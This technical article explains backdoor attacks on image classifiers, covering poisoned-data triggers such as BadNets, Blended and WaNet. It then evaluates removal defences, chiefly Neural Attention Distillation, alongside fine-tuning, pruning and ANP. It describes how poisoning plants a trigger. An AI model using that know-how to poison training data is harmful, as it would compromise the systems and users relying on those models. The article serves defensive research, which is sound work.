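# Removing Backdoors from Neural Networks without Pruning: Attention Distillation and Adversarial Unlearning

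## Backdoors, the defender's position and how a removal is scored

A backdoor in a neural network is behaviour that an attacker plants during training and that appears only when an input carries a certain pattern or alteration, called the trigger. The network works normally on all other inputs. Most research concerns image classifiers, where a triggered picture usually gets one label chosen by the attacker, the target class, whatever the picture shows. Backdoor removal changes a trained network so that the trigger stops working and the network stays accurate on ordinary inputs. Pruning does this by removing or zeroing the neurons, channels or weights that seem to carry the backdoor. The alternative is to keep all the weights and retrain them on a little clean data, either guided by a second network (Neural Attention Distillation, or NAD) or against artificial triggers that the defender generates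 (adversarial unlearning).

In an early demonstration, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (*BadNets*, 2017) planted a backdoor in a traffic-sign detector. They then stuck a yellow Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. The network labelled the stop sign a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

### How poisoned data ties a trigger to a label

The attacker copies some training images, adds the trigger to the copies, gives them the target label and puts them in the training set. The network then learns the backdoor through normal training. For example, when a stop sign with a yellow square on it is labeled "speed limit", the square is the only feature that predicts the label, so the network reduces its training error by learning that the square means "speed limit". Signs without the square keep their true labels, and the network learns them as usual.

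Measuring accuracy on held-out images misses the backdoor because those images don't normally contain the trigger. Gu and colleagues also worked with handwritten digits, using a single bright pixel in the corner as the trigger, and trained a network for each of the 90 ways of turning one digit into another. The error on clean digits was never more than 0.17 percentage points above that of a network trained without a backdoor, and sometimes it was lower. On digits with the pixel, the networks gave the attacker's label at least 99.91% of the time.

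Later attacks changed the form of the trigger, and some left the labels alone. Seven attacks recur in the experiments on removal:

- BadNets stamps a small fixed patch on the image and changes its label.
- The Blended attack comes from Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, who mixed a second picture, such as a cartoon or random noise, faintly into the whole image.
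- For SIG, Barni, Kallas and Tondi (2019), in *A new Backdoor Attack in CNNs by training set corruption*, added a weak ramp or sine wave to images of the target class and left their labels correct.
- Zeng, Pan and colleagues (2022), in *Narcissus*, kept the labels correct too, but optimised the trigger so that it resembles the target class's own features.
- Refool, by Liu, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *Reflection Backdoor*, adds reflections like those in a window pane to correctly labelled images of the target class.
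- Nguyen and Tran (2021), in *WaNet*, bent the image with a small, smooth warp that is hard for people to see.
- The Input-Aware attack, also written IAD or IAB, relies on a generator network that Nguyen and Tran (2020), in *Input-Aware Dynamic Backdoor Attack*, trained to draw a new trigger for each image.

Changing the labels of poisoned pictures makes the trigger easy to learn, but anyone who looks through the data will see the wrong labels. Keeping the correct labels hides the poison but weakens the attack, because the network can learn to predict the label from the picture's ordinary content instead of the trigger. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, Zeng and colleagues found that an arbitrary trigger on correctly labelled images did not work unless it was added to around 70% of the target class. Their optimised trigger needed far less. On the larger Tiny-ImageNet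 set, they altered 0.05% of the training data, and the network assigned 85.81% of triggered test images to the target class. Attacks that change labels can work with an even smaller share of poisoned data. Chen and colleagues achieved a success rate above 90% with about 50 poisoned pictures among some 600,000 faces.

### What the defender has to work with

The defender in this research has a finished model that someone else trained, perhaps a contractor or the owner of an account on a public repository. The attacker's power varies with the attack. *BackdoorBench* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a large public comparison of attacks and defences, classifies BadNets, Blended, SIG and Refool as attacks that only add images to the training data, and WaNet and Input-Aware as attacks that require control of the training itself. *Fine-Pruning* (Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2018) assumes the worst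 case, an attacker who may even set the weights by hand.

The defender can run the model and change its weights, and also has a small clean set of correctly labelled, unpoisoned examples. Li, Lyu and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Attention Distillation*, gave each defence 5% of the training data, or 2,500 images for CIFAR-10. Wu and Wang (2021), in *Adversarial Neuron Pruning Purifies Backdoored Deep Models*, used as few as 500, and Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Unlearning of Backdoors via Implicit Hypergradient*, as few as 100. None of these sets is large enough to train a good new model. Even with enough data, repairing the model would take much less computation than training a new one. Liu and colleagues could retrain the image network AlexNet on clean data within an hour, whereas training it from scratch can take more than six days.

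The defender has no poisoned images and does not know the trigger, the target class, or even whether the model has a backdoor. *Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting* (Zhu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) still starts from much the same position, with models that companies download from platforms such as Hugging Face. The defender can measure how much a repair lowers accuracy on clean images but not whether it removed the backdoor, which only a researcher who planted the backdoor can check. Any rule for when to stop the repair therefore has to rely on clean data alone.

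### Attack success rate and clean accuracy

Researchers score a repair with two numbers. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered inputs that the model assigns to the target class. Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary test inputs that it classifies correctly. A good repair lowers the ASR while leaving clean accuracy unchanged.

Suppose a network sorts pictures into ten classes, and a researcher adds the trigger to 1,000 test images, none of them from the target class. Before the repair, the network assigns 990 of them to the target class, an ASR of 99%. After the repair, it assigns 100 to it, an ASR of 10%.

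That 10% may not be a remnant of the backdoor, because a network that picked one of the ten classes at random would also put about 100 of the 1,000 images in the target class. A perfect network would also reach 10% if the researcher had left target-class images in the test and all classes were equally common, since 100 of the images would belong to the target class. Barni and colleagues therefore averaged their digit results over the other classes only. Liu and colleagues likewise left out target-class images when they chose the most effective reflections for Refool.

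A healthy network with no backdoor should have an ASR well below chance, since it recognises most pictures despite the trigger. If it gets 930 of the 1,000 right and spreads its 70 mistakes evenly over the nine wrong classes, about eight land in the target class, for an ASR of 0.8%. Measured values are of this order. Xu, Xu and Zhu (2026), in *TARE*, trained CIFAR-10 models with too few poisoned images (ten at most) to create a backdoor, and the models they accepted as clean had ASRs of 0.6% to 4.5%. They accepted only models under 5%, so the upper end of that range partly reflects their cut-off. Still, by this standard the repaired network in the example has not returned to normal. Either some of the backdoor is left, or the repair has damaged the network's ability to recognise pictures.

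The ASR cannot settle which. A ruined network that answers at random also scores 10%, and one that calls every picture a frog scores zero, unless frogs happen to be the target. Xu and colleagues make the point in general terms: a defence can pass any test of low ASR by destroying the model, so the test needs a minimum accuracy beside it. (Accuracy lost is not a simple measure either, because most defences also cost accuracy on models that never had a backdoor.)

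### Fine-tuning, pruning and guided retraining

The simplest repair is fine-tuning, in which the defender continues ordinary training on the clean set. Liu and colleagues explained why this can leave a backdoor intact. Gradient descent, the standard training procedure, updates a neuron's weights only when some input activates the neuron. In many backdoored networks, clean images do not activate the neurons that respond to the trigger, so fine-tuning leaves those neurons' weights unchanged. Fine-tuning removed the backdoor from their face recogniser completely, but it only lowered the ASR from 77% to 43.5% in a spoken-digit recogniser.

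Pruning exploits the backdoor neurons' low activation on clean inputs. The defender runs the clean set through the network, records the average activation of each neuron in a late layer, and removes neurons, starting with the least active, until clean accuracy falls by a set amount. This removes neurons that no input uses first, then the backdoor neurons, and finally useful neurons, whose loss lowers accuracy and tells the defender to stop. Stopping at a drop of about 4% reduced the spoken-digit ASR from 77% to 13%. Fine-pruning adds a round of fine-tuning afterwards to recover the lost accuracy. It reduced the ASR to 2%, with accuracy at 98.8%, compared with 99.0% at the start.

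Wu and Wang replaced the rule of thumb about quiet neurons with an optimisation. Their method, Adversarial Neuron Pruning (ANP), disturbs the neurons instead of the images: it scales each neuron's weights and bias up or down by at most a small fraction ε, and picks the scalings that most increase the error on clean images. Backdoored networks break down sooner under this treatment than honest ones do, and they tend to send clean images to the target class with no trigger present. The sensitive neurons are therefore the suspects. ANP gives every neuron a mask value between 0 and 1 and solves

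$$\min_{m\in[0,1]^n}\Big[\alpha\,L(m\odot w,\;b)+(1-\alpha)\max_{\delta,\,\xi\in[-\varepsilon,\varepsilon]^n}L\big((m+\delta)\odot w,\;(1+\xi)\odot b\big)\Big]$$

where L is the loss on the clean set, w and b are the weights and biases, m holds the masks, and δ and ξ are the disturbances. The first term keeps the masked network accurate, the second keeps it stable, and α sets the balance between them. Neurons whose mask ends up below a threshold lose their weights, and no fine-tuning follows. ResNet-18, a common image network, has 11 million weights but only 4,810 neurons, so there are few masks to fit and a small clean set is enough.

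Guided retraining is fine-tuning with an extra objective aimed at the backdoor. NAD pulls the network's internal attention maps towards those of a teacher network, and Zeng and colleagues' I-BAU (Implicit Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning) trains the network to answer correctly despite a generated trigger. Neither method removes any part of the network. Wu and colleagues make the same distinction in BackdoorBench, where they count NAD and I-BAU as tuning, and pruning as a change to the network's structure.

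Fine-tuning and fine-pruning are the usual baselines for newer methods, and their results vary considerably between set-ups. The table gives averages over the six attacks in each of two studies. The ASR before repair was about 99% in the first and 98% in the second.

| Study | Repair | ASR left | Clean accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues: small WideResNet, 5% clean data | Fine-tuning | 37.4% | 2.9 points |
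| | Fine-pruning | 67.0% | 3.0 points |
| Wu and Wang: ResNet-18, 1% clean data | Fine-tuning, learning rate 0.01 | 12.4% | 3.5 points |
| | Fine-tuning, learning rate 0.02 | 3.0% | 7.0 points |
| | Fine-pruning | 21.3% | 2.0 points |
| | ANP | 1.2% | 1.5 points |

Doubling the learning rate made fine-tuning remove more of the backdoor but also doubled the loss of accuracy, so fine-tuning can give a range of results. The two studies differ even more on fine-pruning. Against BadNets on CIFAR-10, it left an ASR of 99.73% in the first study and 5.34% in the second, although the second used less clean data. Li and colleagues suspect their network is the reason, because its last convolutional layer has few neurons and the same ones are probably used for both clean images and the backdoor. Whatever the cause, a baseline's poor score in one set-up is weak evidence against the method in general.

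### The case against pruning and the case for it

The main argument against pruning is that if the neurons that carry the backdoor also do useful work, pruning can't remove the backdoor without damaging the model. Liu and colleagues showed that an attacker can bring this about on purpose. The attacker trains a clean network, prunes its quiet neurons, trains the remainder on poisoned data, and then puts the pruned neurons back with lowered biases so that they stay silent. A defender who starts by pruning the quietest neurons removes only these decoys. For the face recogniser, further pruning did eventually lower the ASR, but by then clean accuracy was below 23% and the model was ruined. For spoken digits, lowering the ASR to the earlier 13% now reduced accuracy by 55% instead of 4%.

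Sharing neurons should make fine-tuning more effective, because clean images now activate the backdoor's neurons and training can change them. The results only partly support this. On traffic signs, where the attacker wanted any wrong label, fine-tuning cut the success rate of the ordinary attack from 99% to 92%, and that of the version built to resist pruning from 90% to 42%. On spoken digits, fine-tuning did slightly worse against the pruning-resistant version, leaving a success rate of 52%, compared with 43.5% for the ordinary attack.

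Some attacks resist pruning even without decoys. Nguyen and Tran gradually pruned their Input-Aware models and found no point where clean accuracy was much higher than the attack success rate. More recently, Zhu and colleagues argued that methods that search for backdoor parameters generally work poorly when clean and backdoor features are entangled.

One advantage of pruning is that the basic version takes little compute, since the defender only runs the network on clean images and never trains it. Some versions need no data. Wu and colleagues list CLP (Channel Lipschitzness-based Pruning) as requiring only the model. ANP also has the best figures in its half of the table, with only 500 images, but its results depend on where the defender sets the threshold. In the BackdoorBench runs by Xu and colleagues, the threshold came from the ASR on the test set, which no real defender can see.

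Shared features are also a problem for methods that keep every weight. When Zeng and colleagues tested Narcissus against existing defences, neither fine-pruning nor I-BAU removed it reliably. They attribute this to the trigger, whose features are as durable in the network as those of the target class, so a repair damages accuracy before it is strong enough to erase the trigger.

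## How attention distillation retrains a backdoored network

Neural Attention Distillation (NAD) combines two older techniques, knowledge distillation and attention transfer.

### Knowledge distillation and attention maps

Knowledge distillation trains one network, the student, to imitate another, the teacher. *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015) used it to transfer what a large network had learned to a small one that takes less computation to run. The teacher's output gives a probability for every class, whereas a label gives only the right one, and even the tiny probabilities of the wrong classes carry information. For example, a network is very unlikely to mistake a BMW for a garbage truck, but far less likely to mistake it for a carrot.

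Because such probabilities are too close to zero to affect training much, Hinton and colleagues softened them. If $z_i$ is a network's raw score for class $i$, the softened probability is

$$q_i=\frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

where a temperature $T$ above the usual value of 1 evens out the distribution. The student learns to match the teacher's softened outputs at the same temperature. On handwritten digits, a small network made 146 test errors after training on labels alone. It made 74 when it also had to match a large network, which itself made 67.

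NAD matches activity inside the network instead of outputs. Its measure of activity comes from *Paying More Attention to Attention* (Zagoruyko and Komodakis, 2016). A layer of an image network produces a stack of channels, each a small grid with one activation value per image position. Zagoruyko and Komodakis collapsed the stack into a single grid, the attention map, assuming that a neuron with a large absolute activation is important for that image. (This is unrelated to the attention mechanism in transformers.) In a face-recognition network, the middle layers' maps were strongest around the eyes, nose and lips, and the last layers' maps covered the whole face.

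In ordinary distillation, matching the attention maps worked better than matching the full activations. A small network trained alone had an error of 8.77% on CIFAR-10. Matching the attention maps of a network twice as wide reduced this to 7.93%, but matching the full activations only reduced it to 8.51%.

### The procedure

The teacher in ordinary distillation is a better network than the student. A defender with a backdoored model has no better network, so Li and colleagues make one out of the model itself:

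1. Copy the backdoored network and fine-tune the copy on the clean set. The copy becomes the teacher.
2. Freeze the teacher's weights.
3. Take the original backdoored network as the student. Run each batch of clean images through both networks and compute their attention maps at several depths.
4. Update the student's weights to reduce both its classification error and the distance between its maps and the teacher's.
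5. Stop after a few epochs (passes through the clean set), keep the student and discard the teacher.

Let $F^l$ be the activations at depth $l$, with $C$ channels of height $H$ and width $W$, and let $F^l_i$ be channel $i$. Li and colleagues consider three attention operators, each of which turns the stack into one $H\times W$ map:

$$\mathcal{A}_{\text{sum}}(F^l)=\sum_{i=1}^{C}|F^l_i|,\qquad \mathcal{A}^p_{\text{sum}}(F^l)=\sum_{i=1}^{C}|F^l_i|^p,\qquad \mathcal{A}^p_{\text{mean}}(F^l)=\frac1C\sum_{i=1}^{C}|F^l_i|^p$$

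The absolute values and powers apply separately at each position. A power $p$ above 1 gives more weight to the strongest activations, and the authors' default is the sum of squares, $\mathcal{A}^2_{\text{sum}}$. The distance between the teacher's map and the student's is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{NAD}}(F^l_T,F^l_S)=\left\|\frac{\mathcal{A}(F^l_T)}{\|\mathcal{A}(F^l_T)\|_2}-\frac{\mathcal{A}(F^l_S)}{\|\mathcal{A}(F^l_S)\|_2}\right\|_2$$

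where $\|\cdot\|_2$ is the ordinary length of a vector. Dividing each map by its length removes its overall strength, so only the pattern counts. Since map values are never negative, the distance runs from 0 for identical patterns to $\sqrt2$, about 1.41, for maps that have no active position in common.

The student minimises the total loss

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{total}}=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}}(F_S(x),y)+\beta\sum_{l=1}^{K}\mathcal{L}_{\text{NAD}}\big(F^l_T(x),F^l_S(x)\big)\Big]$$

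Here $\mathcal{D}$ is the clean set, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}}$ is the cross-entropy classification loss, $K$ is the number of depths and $\beta$ sets the weight of the maps. With $\beta=0$, the method is plain fine-tuning. Li and colleagues compute the maps after each of the three groups of layers in their network. The version in the public benchmark BackdoorBench, *defense.nad*, has a separate $\beta$ for each group.

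### A worked example

Take a layer with two channels on a 2 × 2 grid, and list the positions in the order top left, top right, bottom left, bottom right. Suppose that for some image the activations are:

| | Channel 1 | Channel 2 | Sum of squares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student | (1, 0, 0, 3) | (1, 1, 0, 4) | (2, 1, 0, 25) |
| Teacher | (2, 1, 1, 1) | (2, 1, 0, 1) | (8, 2, 1, 2) |

The student's map has length $\sqrt{630}\approx25.10$ and the teacher's $\sqrt{73}\approx8.54$. Dividing each map by its length gives about (0.08, 0.04, 0, 1.00) for the student and (0.94, 0.23, 0.12, 0.23) for the teacher. The distance between them is about 1.17, which is large given that the maximum is 1.41, because the student is active mainly at the bottom right and the teacher at the top left. With absolute values instead of squares, the distance would be only 0.83.

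Training then changes the student's weights to shrink this distance. The derivative of a squared activation $a^2$ is $2a$, so training pushes each channel in proportion to its own activation, multiplied by a factor that all channels at that position share. In the example, training pushes both channels up at the top left and down at the bottom right. At the top right, it pushes only channel 2, because channel 1 is zero there. At the bottom left, it pushes neither channel because both are zero, even though the teacher is active there.

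### The original tests

Li and colleagues published their results in 2021. They tested six attacks: BadNets, Blended, SIG, Refool, Trojan and clean-label. The Trojan attack derives its trigger from the network's weights. The clean-label attack adds noise to correctly labelled images to make their real content harder to learn, then stamps a patch on them. The researchers tested Refool on GTSRB, a collection of German traffic signs, and the other five attacks on CIFAR-10. They poisoned between 5% and 10% of the training images.

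The network was WRN-16-1, a 16-layer residual network with only about 200,000 weights. With the 5% clean set, NAD trained the network for ten epochs in batches of 64, or about 400 updates on CIFAR-10. The learning rate started at 0.1, a high value for fine-tuning, and fell by a factor of ten every two epochs. NAD applied random crops, flips and Cutout, which blanks out a square of the picture, to the clean images.

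The comparison included fine-tuning, fine-pruning and mode connectivity repair (MCR). MCR trains a path of networks between two endpoint models and uses one from partway along it. To make the comparison with fine-pruning fair, Li and colleagues pruned until its clean accuracy matched NAD's. The ASRs after repair, in percent, were:

| Attack | Fine-tuning | Fine-pruning | MCR | NAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
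| BadNets | 17.18 | 99.73 | 4.65 | 4.77 |
| Trojan | 71.76 | 41.00 | 41.25 | 19.63 |
| Blended | 36.60 | 93.62 | 64.33 | 4.04 |
| Clean-label | 75.08 | 29.88 | 32.95 | 9.18 |
| SIG | 9.18 | 74.26 | 1.62 | 2.52 |
| Refool | 14.38 | 63.49 | 8.76 | 3.18 |
| Average | 37.36 | 67.00 | 25.59 | 7.22 |
| *Clean accuracy lost (points)* | 2.89 | 3.00 | 3.69 | 2.66 |

NAD reduced the mean ASR from 99.04% to 7.22% and lowered clean accuracy by 2.66 points. The other methods lowered clean accuracy only slightly more, so the methods differed mainly in how much of the backdoor they left. MCR was marginally better than NAD against BadNets and SIG but failed against Blended. NAD did worst against the Trojan attack, where the remaining ASR of 19.63% is about twice the rate expected from random guessing among ten classes.

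NAD's lead over fine-tuning depends heavily on how badly fine-tuning did, and fine-tuning has done much better elsewhere. With the same network type and amount of clean data, Xia, Wang and colleagues (2022) measured an average of 6.29% for fine-tuning and 5.70% for NAD in *Eliminating Backdoor Triggers for Deep Neural Networks Using Attention Relation Graph Distillation*.

NAD was much less effective with less clean data. With 1% of the training data, or 500 CIFAR-10 images, the average ASR was still 35.93% and the accuracy loss rose to 4.69 points. With 20%, both NAD and MCR brought the ASR close to zero, about ten points below fine-tuning. Fine-pruning barely improved with the additional data.

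Li and colleagues also tested NAD on attacks that might be harder to defend against. In one, each class had its own target, so the trigger made the network answer with the next class in the list. NAD reduced the attack's success rate from 79% to 9.7%. In another, they moved the BadNets patch to the centre of the image, where the object usually is and a shift of attention would be less obvious. After NAD, this attack succeeded 4% to 6% of the time, whatever the patch's contrast. Fine-tuning worked nearly as well on fainter patches, but at full contrast the attack still succeeded 90.77% of the time.

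Two controls test simpler explanations for the results. The first made random changes to the training images, without a teacher, to see whether these alone could break the link between trigger and label. Cutout left an average ASR of 59.80%, and Mixup, which blends pairs of training images, left 69.69%. The second control retrained the network on correctly labelled images carrying the original trigger, which no real defender has. This reduced the ASR of BadNets to 3.91%, slightly below NAD's figure, but left 25.23% for the clean-label attack, well above NAD's 9.18%. The clean-label result is surprising, because training on the real trigger with correct labels should be the most direct way to break its effect. Li and colleagues think this kind of retraining cannot overcome the combination of adversarial noise and a strong patch, but their retraining recipe may also have been too weak.

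### Choosing the weight, the teacher and the stopping point

A larger $\beta$ removes more of the backdoor but eventually ruins the network. At $\beta=50{,}000$, the repaired model lost more than 50% of its clean accuracy. The authors used 10,000 or 20,000 for the test with the central patch. They recommend increasing $\beta$ until clean accuracy falls below an acceptable level, which a defender can do with clean data alone. In the main tests, however, they set $\beta$ separately for each attack. A real defender can't do this, so the published averages may be somewhat better than the method would achieve in practice.

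These values apply only to one implementation. Zagoruyko and Komodakis used a $\beta$ of about 0.1 for nearly the same loss, which they got by dividing 1,000 by the number of map positions and the batch size. The useful size of $\beta$ changes by orders of magnitude depending on whether the code sums or averages over positions and images.

The choice of operator seems to matter less than the paper suggests. Against BadNets, the attack success rate after five epochs was 4.21% for the sum of squares, 4.60% for the mean of squares, 6.89% for the plain sum and 12.28% for the plain mean. But the plain mean is the plain sum divided by the number of channels, and the normalisation cancels this factor, so the two define the same loss. The gap of more than five points between them must come from something else, such as chance differences between runs. The gap between the plain sum and the sum of squares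 is only half as large, so this test gives little reason to prefer squares.

For the teacher, Li and colleagues compared four pairings:

- **Fine-tuned teacher, backdoored student.** This is the standard method.
- **Backdoored teacher, fine-tuned student.** The ASR fell only slightly.
- **Fine-tuned teacher, fine-tuned student.** The ASR fell drastically.
- **Teacher trained from scratch on the clean set, backdoored student.** The average ASR fell by more than 80%, and the result against the Trojan attack was better than the standard method's. Clean accuracy suffered badly, however.

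A teacher trained from scratch has never seen poisoned data, but it is a poor classifier. In a further test against BadNets, the authors trained five such teachers of different depths and widths, with accuracies between 61% and 65%. All five brought the student's ASR below 5%. The students reached accuracies of 74.5% to 79.1%, compared with 81.2% under the standard method. They were more accurate than their teachers because they started from well-trained weights and also learned from the labels. Even with 20% clean data, the fine-tuned teacher remained the better choice, because the one trained from scratch lowered the ASR by only 0.15 points more and reduced accuracy by 2.5 points more.

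The repair happens quickly and goes through a stage in which the network barely works. In the BadNets run with the sum of squares, the student went through these states:

| After epoch | ASR | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (before repair) | 100% | 85.86% |
| 1 | 1.36% | 47.25% |
| 2 | 9.81% | 77.91% |
| 3 | 5.12% | 81.12% |
| 4 | 5.80% | 80.83% |
| 5 | 4.21% | 81.55% |

ASR is lowest after one epoch, when the network misclassifies more than half of all ordinary pictures. As accuracy recovers, some of the response to the trigger returns, then mostly fades.

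Training for longer is harmful because the student overfits to the teacher, which still has part of the backdoor, as Li and colleagues found when they continued for 20 epochs. Their remedy is early stopping, which ends the repair once accuracy on held-out clean images has stopped improving for a few epochs, for example at epoch 5. Repeating the procedure five times didn't help either, and in some cases the ASR rose by two points.

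### Why training on clean images might weaken the trigger

NAD computes both parts of its loss on clean images. The trigger appears in none of them, so there is no direct penalty for responding to it. Li and colleagues explain the effect with an argument that has four premises:

1. Clean images barely activate the backdoor neurons (the usual explanation for the failures of fine-tuning).
2. An attention map sums over all channels. Backdoor neurons are therefore part of it, and they receive a gradient from it even when clean images leave them idle.
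3. Fine-tuning has already weakened the teacher's response to the trigger and strengthened its useful neurons.
4. Matching the teacher's maps passes this improvement on to the student, and with squared activations it accumulates, so the student ends up cleaner than the teacher.

Measurements by Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) in *Clean Data Can Still Carry Backdoors* support the claim that backdoor neurons are quiet on clean images. They found the four channels that contributed most to the target class on triggered images, then measured the same channels' contribution on 20,000 random clean images. These channels ranked at the 0.6th percentile of ordinary channels for WaNet, the 10th for Refool, and about the 20th for BadNets and Blended, which means that about a fifth of ordinary channels were even quieter for those last two attacks. This may be one reason why methods that look for backdoor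 neurons using only clean data have limited success, as *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation* (2025) reports.

The premise that clean images don't activate backdoor neurons is doubtful in Li and colleagues' own network, because it conflicts with their explanation of why fine-pruning fails. If backdoor neurons and useful neurons are heavily mixed, clean images do activate the backdoor neurons. The two explanations are compatible only if the mixing is partial or differs between layers. Their attention maps can't resolve this conflict, because the maps were made from images that carry the trigger.

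The premise about gradients needs qualifying, because the sum of squares gives no gradient to a neuron whose activation is exactly zero, as the worked example shows. The sum does affect neurons that are faintly active. If such a neuron has the same activation in the teacher and the student, a loss that compares the networks channel by channel does not change it. A loss that compares maps still changes it whenever the student's total at that position is wrong. Since a channel in these networks applies the same weights at every position, a change that comes from one part of a clean image also alters the channel's response to a trigger in the corner. However, the loss does not target the backdoor specifically, since at any given position it pushes all active channels in the same direction, whether they serve the backdoor or not.

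The best experimental support for summing over channels is a comparison with raw activation maps. Against BadNets, matching attention maps left an ASR of 3.81%, while matching raw maps channel by channel left 98.44%, with similar clean accuracy. Plain fine-tuning with no matching left 17.18%, so matching raw maps seems to have stopped fine-tuning from working. This is probably because the teacher is a fine-tuned copy of the student, and the two still have almost the same activations on clean images. Forcing the student to match those activations keeps it close to its backdoored starting point.

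In *Fine-tuning is Not Fine*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) adapted NAD to networks that classify graphs such as molecules. They agree that the two models differ very little on clean data, but in their tests matching raw representations did no harm. On a set of protein graphs with 5% clean data, it left an average ASR of 64% across three types of network, compared with 71% for fine-tuning. The dramatic failure of raw maps in Li and colleagues' test may therefore be specific to their set-up, which covered a single attack.

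The swapped pairing is good evidence that the teacher's condition matters. The distance between two attention maps is the same in both directions, so a backdoored student with a fine-tuned teacher starts with the same attention loss as a fine-tuned student with a backdoored teacher. Yet the standard pairing removed most of the backdoor, while the swapped pairing achieved little. The result for two fine-tuned networks is harder to explain. If both started as the same network, as the description suggests, their maps were identical at first and the student had nothing to learn from them. The ASR still fell drastically, although Li and colleagues report that repeated rounds of plain fine-tuning brought no further improvement.

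Imitation on clean images could plausibly change how a network treats images it never trains on. Hinton and colleagues removed every 3 from the images they used for distillation. After they corrected the student's general bias against the missing class, it recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test set. Similarly, a teacher with a partial backdoor could pass it on. Lee and colleagues found no sign of this with the older triggers when they trained new students on clean ImageNet pictures to imitate backdoored teachers. The teachers had ASRs above 96%, and every student's was below 1%. But unlike NAD's student, those students started without a backdoor.

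The explanation of how the student becomes cleaner than its teacher is the weakest part of the argument. Against the clean-label attack, fine-tuning left an ASR of 75.08%. NAD's teacher is made in nearly the same way, yet its student had an ASR of 9.18%. Imitation alone can't produce such a gap, because a perfect imitator would have the teacher's ASR. Li and colleagues say the effect accumulates through the squared maps, but their other results don't fit this well. Repeating the procedure did not lower the ASR further, and training the student for longer made it overfit to the teacher's remaining flaws.

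The epoch-by-epoch figures suggest that the attention loss may instead work mostly by disturbing the student. The heavily weighted loss and high learning rate first move the student far from its original state, and accuracy falls to 47%. The clean images then rebuild the classifier, but they contain nothing that would rebuild the response to the trigger. The attention loss would still matter, since fine-tuning with the same settings left much more of the backdoor. This explanation would also account for why teachers with an accuracy of just over 60% removed the backdoor about as well as a good one. A test with scrambled or unrelated maps of equal weight could distinguish the two explanations. If those maps also removed the backdoor, the content of the teacher's maps would matter little.

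## Does matching attention maps do the work?

An experiment by Xu and colleagues comes close to testing whether the content of the teacher's maps matters. They planted a BadNets backdoor in 14 separately trained ResNet-18 models and ran NAD with 5% clean data. When the teacher was a copy fine-tuned at a learning rate of 0.01, which still had the backdoor, NAD removed the backdoor from none of the 14 models. With a teacher fine-tuned at 0.05, which had lost the backdoor, NAD succeeded on 13. Removal here means an ASR of at most 5% and an accuracy loss of at most 20 points.

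| Repair | Models cleared | Mean ASR left |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning at 0.01 | 0 of 14 | 85.6% |
| Fine-tuning at 0.05 | 14 of 14 | 1.8% |
| NAD, teacher at 0.05, student at 0.01 | 13 of 14 | 2.2% |

NAD's student trained at a learning rate of 0.01, where fine-tuning alone failed on every model, so the attention loss clearly had an effect. But the teacher had already lost the backdoor, so the defender could have kept the teacher instead. The advantage of matching was higher clean accuracy. Fine-tuning at 0.05 lowered clean accuracy by 4.28 points, measured on eight models fine-tuned at that rate, while NAD lowered it by 1.49. In this set-up, strong fine-tuning removed the backdoor, and matching transferred the removal to a student with about a third of the accuracy loss.

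The experiment does not fully rule out that the attention loss works by disturbing the student. A teacher fine-tuned at a higher learning rate differs more from the backdoored model, so matching its maps also disturbs the student more. The experiment also covers only BadNets, one of the easier backdoors to remove.

### A teacher that still has the backdoor

NAD's teacher may still carry the backdoor because it starts as a copy of the backdoored model. Xu, Tao and colleagues argue in *MEDIC* that NAD's effectiveness depends on how well the first fine-tuning step works. The failure with the first teacher above supports their argument.

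Li and colleagues also removed the BadNets backdoor with teachers trained from scratch, which partly answers the objection. A defender who distrusts the fine-tuned copy can therefore use a teacher that is certainly clean, with some loss of accuracy. The objection still applies to the standard method, which uses a fine-tuned teacher.

A flawed teacher seems to have been good enough in Li and colleagues' clean-label test, where the student ended up far cleaner than a fine-tuned model. One possible reason this worked for them but not for Xu and colleagues is the student's learning rate, which started at 0.1 in Li's tests and was only 0.01 in Xu's. A student trained at 0.1 moves far from its backdoored state regardless of which teacher is used.

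Without the trigger, the defender cannot directly check the teacher for the backdoor. If the BadNets result holds more widely, it is safer to fine-tune the teacher aggressively and accept its loss of accuracy, since the student can avoid much of that loss.

### How much matching adds to fine-tuning

Because the teacher is itself a fine-tuned model, plain fine-tuning is the comparison that matters most. The gap between the two methods varies enormously between studies:

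| Study and attack | ASR after fine-tuning | ASR after NAD |
|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, six attacks | 37.4% | 7.2% |
| Xia and colleagues, the same six | 6.3% | 5.7% |
| Xu and colleagues, BackdoorBench, BadNets | 1.5% | 1.4% |
| Xu and colleagues, BackdoorBench, Blended | 87.5% | 67.6% |
| Xu and colleagues, own code, BadNets | 36.9% | 48% |

Xia and colleagues followed the original tests closely, giving every method the same number of epochs, starting learning rate and image preprocessing as NAD. Fine-tuning and augmentation accounted for nearly all of the backdoor removal. The attention maps lowered the average ASR by only about 0.6 points, and NAD's average accuracy was slightly below that of fine-tuning (79.04% against 79.31%). On the SIG attack, NAD left a higher ASR than fine-tuning did (11.78% against 9.12%).

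Some of their backdoors were weak before any repair. The clean-label attack succeeded only 46% of the time, and Blended 79%. But the Trojan attack started at 99.8%, and fine-tuning still reduced it to 3.57%, whereas Li and colleagues' fine-tuning had left it at 71.76%. Augmentation alone is unlikely to explain this difference, since Cutout without a teacher worked poorly in the original controls. The cause is unclear, and the difference matters because NAD's reputation depends on outperforming fine-tuning.

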